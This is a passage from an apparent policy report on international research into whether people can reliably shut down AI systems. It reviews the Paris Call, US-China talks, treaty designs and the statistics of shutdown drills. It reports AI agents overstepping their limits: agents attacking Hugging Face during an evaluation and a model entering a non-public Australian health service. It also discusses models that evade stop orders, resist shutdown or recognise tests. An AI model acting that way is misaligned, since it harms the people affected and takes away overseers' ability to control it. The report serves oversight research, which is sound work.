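The important passage on override is the developers' promise to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". These operations include training and internal use, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Both companies and Britain have signed, although the British government had earlier rejected calls for an AI kill switch.

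The words "within their control" exclude the hardest cases. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish models that anyone can download, and they cannot shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. The promise also does not cover a copy that has escaped the developer's control. Restricting or pausing a model counts as well as shutting it down fully. The promise does not specify how fast a shutdown must be or how often it may fail, and it does not require companies to test that they can carry one out.

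Other parts of the Paris Call could support such tests. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with loss of control as one of its main concerns. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold stress test results. If developers added their times from alarm to confirmed halt to the repository, outsiders could begin to compare those times. OpenAI has already published a similar figure for its alert on 19 July.

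Critics doubted that the promises would have much effect. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa did not object to its contents, but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

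Also in November, a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Such a framework could include override research. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in early December. Asking for limits is different from asking for research, but a limit that depends on stopping a system needs evidence that somebody can stop it.

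### How close each call comes

| Call | Research? | International? | About override? | Feasibility open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, 2023 | Yes, on AI safety in general | Yes, through a network of institutions | Yes, shutdown of every copy | No, shutdown is a requirement |
| Beijing, 2024 | Mainly red lines | Yes | Indirectly, by banning abilities that make a system hard to stop | Not addressed |
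| Venice, 2024 | Yes, on safety and verification | Yes, with international funds | Control in general | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Yes | A shared agenda, but no joint programme | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai dialogue, 2025 | Yes, on safe design | Yes, on standards and verification | Partly, through systems that undermine control | Partly |
| Hinton, 2025 | Yes, on benevolence | Yes, with shared results | No, he proposes an alternative | He expects off switches to fail |
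| Call for Control, September 2026 | Mainly testing and standards | Yes | Control in general | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Mainly evaluation methods | Yes, with a shared repository | Yes, developers' shutdown mechanisms | No |

None of the calls in the table commits a sum of money, assigns staff or sets a date for research on override. The Ditchley signatories named a proportion of spending and the Venice signatories proposed funds, but neither group controlled the budgets. The Paris signatories controlled budgets but promised a framework and a repository without saying who would pay for them or when they would be ready.

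The eight calls also came from overlapping groups of people, so they are not eight independent judgements. Of the eight people on the Singapore committee, five had signed the Ditchley statement, and a sixth, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, had signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Bengio helped to convene the Ditchley meeting, sat on the Singapore committee, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and took part in the Paris meeting.

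Chinese and American scientists have repeatedly agreed on joint statements, but neither government signed the September declaration, and neither had signed the Paris Call when BetaKit reported on it. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft partly make up for this, because these American companies can test their own shutdown mechanisms without waiting for the US government. No Chinese developer is on either list of Paris signatories, so a study built on the Paris Call would begin with access to some of the leading American models but only those Chinese models that anyone can download.

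## The argument for doing the research internationally

The case for studying override internationally rests on five premises:

1. Nobody knows whether people will still be able to override AI systems reliably as the systems improve.
2. Research can reduce that uncertainty soon enough to matter.
3. Companies and single countries will do too little of this research, or other people will not believe their results.
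4. Rival countries gain from sharing what they find.
5. Sharing does not create a larger danger than it removes.

Someone who rejects one of these may still want a smaller project. If rivals would never share their findings, for instance, allies still could.

### Does anybody already know the answer?

President Trump and Hinton, among others, talk as though they know whether humans can reliably override advanced AI, though they give opposite answers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. None of the three has a measurement to back up his view. Operators who own the machines and decide to halt an agent have usually managed it, so the uncertainty is mainly about agents that have spread,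 agents that evade attempts to stop them, and systems more capable than today's.

Uncertainty justifies research only if an answer could change somebody's decision. Suppose officials are deciding whether to let AI agents run part of an electricity grid. Going ahead is worth 10 if the override works when they need it and −50 if it doesn't. They put the chance that it works at 90%, so going ahead is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, and they do it. If a study could first tell them whether the override works, they would go ahead only if it did, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The study is therefore worth up to 5 to them, or nothing if they would go ahead whatever it found.

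### Can a study keep up?

Large studies are slow. Governments commissioned the first *International AI Safety Report* in November 2023 and got the full version 14 months later, even though it only reviewed existing research. AI has moved quickly. Palisade Research's maths quizzes date from 2025, and the attack on Hugging Face came the next summer. Casper and colleagues estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by a year at most. If so, by the time a 14-month study of today's best model appeared, anyone could probably download an equally capable one.

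Proposals for AI treaties also have to deal with rules going out of date. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of these proposals. Under one, countries would meet at least once a year to revise the amount of computing power above which rules apply. Other researchers cited in the review think this threshold may need revising every couple of months.

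A single large study would probably come too late, but a rolling programme might not. Researchers could spend three months agreeing on a drill and trying it on open models, then repeat the drill on each major new model. METR learned a good deal from six days at OpenAI, though the visit left important questions open. Researchers can't test a system that doesn't exist yet, but a trend could give some warning. If the failure rate in the same drill rose from 1% to 3% to 9% over three generations of models, officials would have a reason to act before the fourth.

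Governments might use even a fast programme as an excuse to delay rules. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries signed a statement that called a deeper understanding of AI security important but offered only voluntary measures. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called it "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Free Malaysia Today. Stuart Russell was less critical, but he too wanted countries to turn the promises into binding law.

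Whether research delays rules depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast the researcher Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply evidence that it is safe. Under the first approach, there are no restrictions until the research produces a result, while under the second, developers have to wait for it. Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by setting a provisional requirement now, such as halting any model in the company's own data centre within ten minutes, and revising the figure once drills show what is achievable.

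### Why not leave it to companies and single countries?

Economists would call the results of such research a public good. One country's use of a finding doesn't leave less for others, and once someone has published it, nobody can keep others from benefiting. Suppose ten countries would each gain 30 from a study that costs 100. A country that paid for the study alone would lose 70, but if all ten split the cost equally, each would be 20 better off. A country that refused to pay while the other nine went ahead would do better still, because it would keep the full 30. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson used this kind of reasoning to explain why groups often fail to provide things that all their members want. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) draws on his work to explain failures to coordinate on AI.

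This argument probably explains less than it seems to. In the example, a country that expected to gain 150 would pay for everything itself. Putting a few hundred agents on a closed network costs little by the standards of a large AI company, and companies have their own reasons to test their off switches, since an incident like the one at Hugging Face hurts them too. But they lack a reason to publish the results, because a high failure rate would be useful to competitors, regulators and anyone who wanted to sue.

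A developer that certifies its own off switch also decides which drills to run, when to stop and which results to release, so it can mislead people without falsifying anything. If a switch fails once in 100 attempts on average, a round of 300 drills has only about a 5% chance of passing without a failure. But if the company runs ten rounds, blames the failures on early technical problems and publishes only its best round, it has about a 40% chance of showing a clean record. Registering the drills in advance and letting outsiders count the failures would prevent this.

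A national institute could do that counting, so the conflict of interest is a reason for independent research more than for international research. The reason to do the research internationally is that people in one country are exposed to another country's AI systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australians had a stake in whether an American company could halt its agents, but they had no part in testing whether it could.

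Australia might accept an American institute's assurance, but China would be less likely to, because its officials could suspect the institute of protecting American companies. Americans would probably be just as suspicious of a Chinese certificate. Scholefield and colleagues add that competition between states can lead them to neglect safety, which gives other countries some reason for suspicion.

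Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that no leader, company or nation "can manage this alone". But *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that extensive testing is easiest for a few well-funded companies. That is a reason to design drills that a small developer can afford.

A favourable result may create false assurance if outsiders believe it. Suppose better engineering cuts an override's failure rate to a tenth, and reassured operators then put agents into 20 times as many dangerous jobs. The number of failed stops would double. Scholefield and colleagues note the UK AI Security Institute's warning that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. The risk of false assurance seems a better reason to certify only narrow claims than to avoid the research, because operators already deploy agents with no published failure rate.

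### Do rivals gain from sharing?

Hinton's proposal for shared national research assumes that countries would cooperate to prevent an AI takeover. In an interview reported by Jin and Qian (2025) in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, he said that all countries want to prevent one and that any country with a good method would happily share it.

Probably no government wants to lose control of its own AI, but Hinton's conclusion doesn't follow from that alone. A government may care much less about whether its rival stays in control, or may accept some risk in return for a lead. It may also worry that the rival will use research on stopping AI agents to disable the government's own military agents.

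Whether a country gains from sharing safety research with a rival depends on how much advantage it loses and whether the rival shares in return. Suppose an AI accident would do 100 units of damage in the country where it happened and 20 in the other. One country discovers a better off switch, which would lower its rival's chance of an accident by four percentage points. Sharing it would reduce the giver's expected damage by 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 units and the rival's by 0.04 × 100 = 4. If the giver would lose less than 0.8 units of advantage by sharing, it should share even if it gets nothing back. If it would lose 2, a gift would leave it 1.2 worse off, but swapping equally good findings would leave each country 4 + 0.8 − 2 = 2.8 better off. Each would do better still by taking the other's finding and keeping its own.

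Dasdan thinks dilemmas of this kind make AI harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were, partly because civilian and military uses are hard to separate and compliance is hard to verify. Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation, but only if the parties are patient, expect the dealings to continue and can see what the other side does. Dasdan's argument is about restraint in developing AI, though, and a country gives up far more by holding back development than by sharing a drill result. A country can also see whether the other side has sent its results, even if it can't tell whether they are complete.

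### The Cold War precedent

The United States once shared a safety idea with its main enemy. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies, so that nobody could arm one without a code from higher up. That December, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, explained the principle in a public speech but kept the designs secret. He spoke partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, since a stolen or misused Soviet warhead could have killed Americans too.

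Sharing the locks themselves was harder. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but withheld its most advanced locks, partly because they could have revealed how American warheads worked. Pakistani officials feared that American equipment would contain a hidden kill switch. If a country were offered a rival's software for halting its own AI systems, it would have the same fear, with good reason. Countries could more easily share a drill, or share the principle behind a mechanism and let each build its own.

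The comparison with warheads is imperfect, and the differences mostly make AI harder. A warhead can't study its lock or copy itself, as an AI might. A good lock also did little to make a warhead more profitable, whereas a company with a reliable off switch could sell its agents to hospitals and banks that would otherwise refuse them. The company would therefore lose more by giving the method away.

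### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, shortly before the two presidents met in Washington.

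At that summit the governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold another round in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, EconoTimes reports. In 1971, by contrast, Washington and Moscow agreed in writing to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war.

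The topic closest to override research came up in a speech by Bessent on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject.

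Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control but no limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should continue to make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how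 anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Shenzhen agreement concerns who starts an operation. Even if both governments keep it, an officer who approves an attack by autonomous drones may have no way to call them back. An override study would test whether the officer could.

The two sides also distrust each other's reasons for talking. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommended the dialogue because it would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce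 Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed on 24 November that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing an AI system. The second round of the two countries' AI dialogue was due that month, on the 27th according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the two countries may prefer to start with something easy that builds trust, such as farm trade. Within AI, a shared method for timing shutdown drills might be one of the easiest things to agree on.

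### American objections to global governance

Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation in Delhi, said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He has not been entirely consistent, though. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that after meeting Xi in November, he said both leaders want regulations.

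American officials have mostly objected to foreign control over AI, but the US government signed the Delhi statement and is setting up a channel with China. It might therefore accept a study that only measures how well override mechanisms work, while refusing one whose organisers could order a company to stop. The objection would still partly apply, because other governments could make sales of AI in their countries conditional on a published failure rate. American officials who want to prevent that have a reason to stay out of the study, but other countries would then write the drills.

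### What to publish

Someone who has stolen an agent could use a flaw in its override mechanism to keep it running, and someone who wants to paralyse a hospital could use one to shut down the hospital's agents. Publishing the test scenarios online creates a further problem, because developers train models on text from the internet and later models may learn to recognise when they are being tested.

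| Finding | Main danger | How to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Drill standards, such as what counts as a failed stop | Very little | Publish |
| Failure rates for a type of mechanism | Little, if averaged over several operators | Publish with the conditions and causes |
| Failure rate of a named company's switch | Shows attackers an easy target | Tell the company and its regulator, and publish after repairs |
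| A specific flaw | Attackers block the stop or trigger it | Tell everyone affected at once, and publish later |
| Scenarios, and clues that reveal a drill | Models learn what testers look for | Keep among testers and replace regularly |
| Models trained to resist shutdown | Someone copies or releases them | Keep in secure laboratories |

Testers can put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training. This helps only if developers look for the string and nobody reposts the scenarios without it.

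Secrecy can also do harm. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his staff when they tried to use those models against the July attack, so they turned to an open model from China. If testers share too little of what they find, other defenders may be in the same position. Roytburg reports that Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A country shut out of the findings could go on using an off switch that others know to be faulty.

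For most flaws, delaying publication is probably better than permanent secrecy. Software security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A flaw in a chip would need longer, because the fix might mean replacing the hardware.

Test scenarios need tighter restrictions, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of institutes that hold them. If each of 20 institutes has a 2% chance of leaking the scenarios in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. With five institutes, it is about 10%. A larger programme could give each institute its own scenarios, so that one leak would spoil only some of the tests.

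Countries that don't trust each other could share results without handing over models or scenarios. Each would run the agreed drill on its own systems, in its own secure facility, while observers from the other side counted the failures. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Drill standards and average failure rates would meet that condition.

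Urgent flaws need to be reported before the next meeting. If a Chinese team found that agents built on a widely used open model kept working after a stop order, American hospitals using the same model would need to know that day. The new incident channel could carry the warning, provided the two governments agreed beforehand that a failed drill counts as an incident even when nobody has been hurt.

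## Proposed joint laboratories, treaty bodies and standard setters

An incident channel could carry a warning about a faulty off switch, but someone has to run the test that finds the fault. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed several international bodies that might run such tests, ranging from a laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on the most advanced AI to a registry of accidents. None of these bodies exists yet, and none would have override testing as its main purpose.

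### A "CERN for AI"

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. Scientists from every signatory country would study how to control very powerful systems, working in a closed facility with an isolated network. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, calls the consortium a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

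MAGIC would also regulate AI companies. Only MAGIC could train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Miotti describes this limit as around the size of ChatGPT. MAGIC or a regulator it had certified would oversee companies whose training runs were smaller but still risky. The signatory governments would presumably pay for this work.

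MAGIC would also build an emergency system that monitors for dangers, alerts officials, and lets regulators halt training or withdraw a model from use. Miotti wants regulators to practise using it regularly and measure how long they take. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to an override study, but the drills would mainly test officials and their contacts at AI companies. Even if a regulator cut off a model's customers within ten minutes, that would not show that the model's delegated tasks had ended.

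Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. About 25 states now pay for it, roughly in proportion to their national incomes, and each has one vote on its council. CERN runs the accelerators, while universities around the world help design the experiments and send scientists to work on them. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. In 2012 two teams using different detectors announced that they had found a particle matching the Higgs boson, and each result made the other more believable.

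An override study could copy much of how CERN works. Countries could share the cost of a large closed test network, let outside teams bring their own drills, and have two teams measure the same failure rate independently. MAGIC would have an international staff like CERN's but little of its openness. Its scientists would need security clearances, so American and Chinese officials would have to approve each other's researchers. Outsiders could not repeat an experiment on a model that only MAGIC possessed.

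The comparison with CERN is also weaker because companies own the best AI models, whereas no company had a better accelerator than CERN's. A joint laboratory would have to borrow those models, force their owners to hand them over, or train its own at enormous expense. Miotti's cap removes this difficulty by forbidding companies to compete, but that is a much larger political demand than funding a laboratory.

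The laboratory could also create a dangerous system itself. Miotti would let MAGIC build more powerful AI only once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. But the best evidence about whether people can stop a new system would come from trying to stop it, which requires building it first. The laboratory could test each model before training a slightly stronger one, but anyone who stole one of those models would still have something more dangerous than anything allowed outside. A laboratory devoted to studying override could avoid much of this risk by testing existing models without training more capable ones.

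MAGIC would also judge its own work. If its drills showed that people could not reliably halt its newest model, its staff would have to report a result that might end their project. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a separate body.

### Separating the laboratory from its judges

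*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a treaty. Countries would first agree on general aims and then negotiate a protocol for each problem, as they have done for climate change. An early protocol would cover dangers to public safety, including loss of control over AI.

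The protocol would sort AI systems by the global risk they pose. Systems with negligible risk would face no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. An international laboratory would have the sole right to develop and run systems whose risk was higher but still tolerable. Nobody could build anything riskier until adequate safety and control mechanisms were available. Applying that rule would require judging whether the mechanisms were adequate, and override research could help with that judgement.

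Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose dividing the work among five bodies. A council of governments would set the limits and decide on sanctions, a scientific commission would assess the risks, and an agency would write licensing standards and check that countries followed them. A laboratory would do safety research for everyone, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The agency would gain access to companies mostly through national bodies it had accredited to license and audit them. The proposal does not include a budget.

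When experts disagree about a system's risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the commission to produce a range of estimates and regulators to rely on the most cautious ones. That approach would reward developers for running drills. After 300 drills without a failure, a cautious regulator would assume that a switch fails 1% of the time. After 3,000, it would assume 0.1%, even if nobody had improved the switch.

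They suggest that politicians could adopt a level of risk that other industries already tolerate. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year. Suppose the council applied that limit to an AI data centre that needed an emergency stop once a year, where any failed stop would be a catastrophe. The switch could fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, and supporting that claim would take about 30,000 drills without a failure. If the data centre needed an emergency stop only once in ten years, one failure in 1,000 attempts would be acceptable, and 3,000 drills would be enough.

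Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that they do not know how much assurance to require, who should measure it, or whether it can be obtained for an unprecedented technology. Their proposed laboratory might have to refrain from training the most powerful models it could, because existing safeguards might not keep them under control.

### Giving national institutes the power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits but not create a new laboratory. Developers who use more than a set amount of computation to train a model would have to let auditors examine their models, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Governments already fund such institutes, so this would probably be the quickest of the treaty designs to set up.

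Research would mainly help keep the treaty's rules up to date. Scholefield and colleagues propose measures that countries could adopt at once and a structure that can change as scientists learn more. An override drill would fit into the audit of how a company manages risk, since it tests staff and their procedures as well as software.

They also discuss an idea of Righetti's that would suit such a drill. He recommends first imagining a result that would clearly persuade policymakers to intervene, then designing a practical test that could produce it. His example is a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. For override, the persuasive result might be an agent that keeps moving money for an hour after its operator correctly orders it to stop.

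The treaty would select models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is less suitable for a study of override. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposed thresholds and found that they ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Training computation is at best a rough guide to what a model can do, and probably a worse guide to how hard it is to stop. A modest model with access to bank accounts and hundreds of other companies' machines could be harder to stop than a much larger one confined to a single laboratory. A treaty on override would also need a threshold based on where an agent can act.

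The power to pause development also would not cover systems already in use. An institute could order a company to pause training its next model while thousands of copies of the current one kept running. The treaty would need to give the institute a separate power to order those copies stopped, at least for the length of a drill.

### A halt first and research afterwards

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, thinks countries should stop developing more capable AI before they try to learn how to control it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and they expect that it might have to last decades.

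Their agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's. By their count, 50 to 100 models had already passed that limit by mid-2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

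Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If 16 chips were the right limit today, three years at that rate would reduce it to about 0.6 of a chip. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

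The United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council, and each would have a veto. Council members would fund the agreement through assessed contributions. A technical body would receive the code, training data and saved versions of every model above the lower limit, and could order a pause if a model behaved worryingly. But either council member could veto the body's decisions, so it could presumably protect one of its own companies from a pause.

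The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a different version of the treaty. This version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-country council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, but most decisions would need only a majority. All parties would contribute money on a scale derived from the UN's, and could give extra for safety research and test facilities.

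The website's version also contains a rule that bears directly on override. If inspectors could not be sure that a group of chips was obeying the treaty, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors or approved equipment would then keep checking that they stayed off, a step the other proposals pay little attention to. The rule covers only chips that inspectors have already located, in countries that have agreed to cooperate.

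The draft would let countries sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware if other measures could not stop a violation. That is also an override mechanism, but nobody could rehearse it fully, and a mistake might start a war.

Research on stopping AI could continue during the halt. Scher and colleagues would still allow people to use existing models, so a team could run thousands of drills on them. Experiments that trained models to resist or accept shutdown would need no approval if they used less than 10²² FLOP. Larger experiments could use only training methods on an approved list, so a new method for making models accept shutdown would first have to be added to the list.

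The halt would solve one of the main problems with an override study, which is that its results go out of date with each new model. But researchers could then test only today's systems, and people mostly worry about more capable ones. The technical body could partly solve this by allowing larger training runs for safety evaluations.

Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems (how to give AI systems goals that fit human interests) for years and agreed on which methods work. A perfect record in shutdown drills would not meet that condition, since they doubt that people could recover from a failure with a superintelligence. They admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose starting with measures that build confidence and make each side's activities more visible. Shared drills could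 be one of those measures, whatever a country thinks of the eventual ban.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a letter asking for a less powerful body. The body would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of incidents in which systems broke out of their limits. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They Are Proven Safe* (2026) reports that the signatories want developers to begin by cutting these systems off from outside networks (air-gapping).

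According to the news site Arab48, the signatories say that improving a model's behaviour and building barriers around it are separate tasks, both of them necessary. They recognise that a model often needs outside connections to be useful, and want common rules for allowing them. Developers would have to report every containment failure to the new body, which would later publish the reports. The letter gives the body no legal authority. Governments and experts would help design it, and presumably help decide its membership and funding.

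The letter also takes account of the view that recent incidents were engineering failures, describing some of them as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, who holds that view, did not sign. But someone who agrees with him about the cause could still support containment standards, because such standards would prevent badly built test environments.

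Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act requires a stop button but does not create an international record of what happens when people use it. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had discussed a separate idea, a technology stability board, with other G7 ministers in September. Arab48 reports that the board would assess models.

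The letter's signatories ask for standards and records, not experiments. They do not request research on override mechanisms, which have to work even after containment fails.

The registry could provide useful evidence about override if each report included how people stopped the system, how long they took and how they confirmed that it had stopped. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, one of the signatories, compares the registry to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. But aviation authorities also know how many flights take off. The registry would likewise have to record successful stops, because twenty failed stops in a year would mean a failure rate of 1% if operators had issued 2,000 stop orders, but 10% if they had issued 200.

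Companies would also need a reason to report honestly. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots can report their own mistakes. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI registry could similarly protect companies that report near misses, while leaving courts free to deal with actual harm.

### The designs compared

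| Design | Members and funding | Access to models | Power to act | Link to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Signatory countries, which would presumably pay | Trains its own and regulates companies | Enforces a cap and can halt training or use | Timed halting drills |
| Framework Convention | Countries that sign, with no budget proposed | Audits by accredited national bodies, plus a joint laboratory | Council sets limits and decides on sanctions | Adequate control could make a banned system lawful |
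| Conditional treaty | Member countries, through their AI safety institutes | Audits of models, security and management | Institutes can pause development | Audits could include a drill |
| MIRI's agreement | United States and China at first, through assessed contributions | Code, data and saved versions of larger models | Can pause training, subject to either country's veto | Drills on existing models could continue |
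| Website's version | All parties, with a 15-seat council and contributions based on the UN scale | Similar, plus continuous monitoring of chips | Majority votes, with force as a last resort | Inspectors confirm that chips are off |
| October 2026 letter | To be settled with governments and experts | Reports of containment failures | No legal authority so far | Registry could record failed and successful stops |

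### Does a stop order reach every copy within an hour?

Few of the powers in the table would help a body answer a specific question, such as whether a stop order reaches every copy of a model within an hour. The answer is already no for models that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could not feasibly prevent people from using them. OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times their limit, yet it can run on a single H100. A person could run 16 copies without exceeding the number of chips that MIRI's inspectors would ignore.

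The question is worth testing for a closed model. Suppose a company runs 50,000 copies in its own data centres and those of several cloud providers, some of them abroad. An hour after the stop order, inspectors check 1,000 copies at random. If ten of the 50,000 are still running, the inspectors have about an 18% chance of finding at least one. They would need to check about 13,000 copies for a 95% chance, or 47,500 if only one copy were still running. Sampling is therefore a poor way to show that every copy has stopped, and the inspectors would need automatic records from every machine.

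Those records could still omit a copy that everyone had forgotten, like the version of its research models that OpenAI overlooked in July. To test for this, inspectors could plant 200 copies in obscure parts of the system without telling the staff who carry out the stop. If the stop order reached all 200, the inspectors could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than about 1.5% of copies hidden in similar places. The test would provide little evidence about copies that a thief or the model itself had hidden.

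The body running this test would need:

- records of every running copy from the developer and each cloud provider
- readings of power use and network traffic from equipment that the company could not alter
- permission to plant copies and to choose the time of the drill
- the right to keep watching for several days, in case something restarts the model.

Inspectors would not need the training data or code, and they could leave the model's weights in the company's hands. This access would be broad but shallow, so a company would risk fewer of its secrets than under most of the proposed treaties. If inspectors also wanted to know whether the model would try to evade an override order, they would need much deeper access, including permission to train it to resist.

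MAGIC could easily run the test on its own models, but all the copies would be in one secure facility, so the result would be nearly useless for a commercial model. Its regulators' drills with companies would be more informative. The website's treaty would put inspectors or monitoring equipment in every declared data centre to detect the fall in power use. The monitoring would also need to identify what each chip was running, because a data centre might immediately give the freed chips to another customer.

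The Framework Convention's agency seems better suited because it would license developers, users and providers of computing power, any of whom could be running copies. It could make the drill a condition of each licence. The body proposed in the scientists' letter could define what counts as a copy and publish the results, but it would need companies to volunteer.

The smallest arrangement that could answer the question is probably a group of national institutes with access to the data centres where the model runs. An American institute could count the copies in Virginia but would need a partner to count those in Ireland or Singapore. The institutes would have to agree on a single start time and get permission to enter in advance, because even under the website's treaty a country would have up to 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and they could arrive long after the hour had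 ended.

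## Scientific panels that assess the evidence

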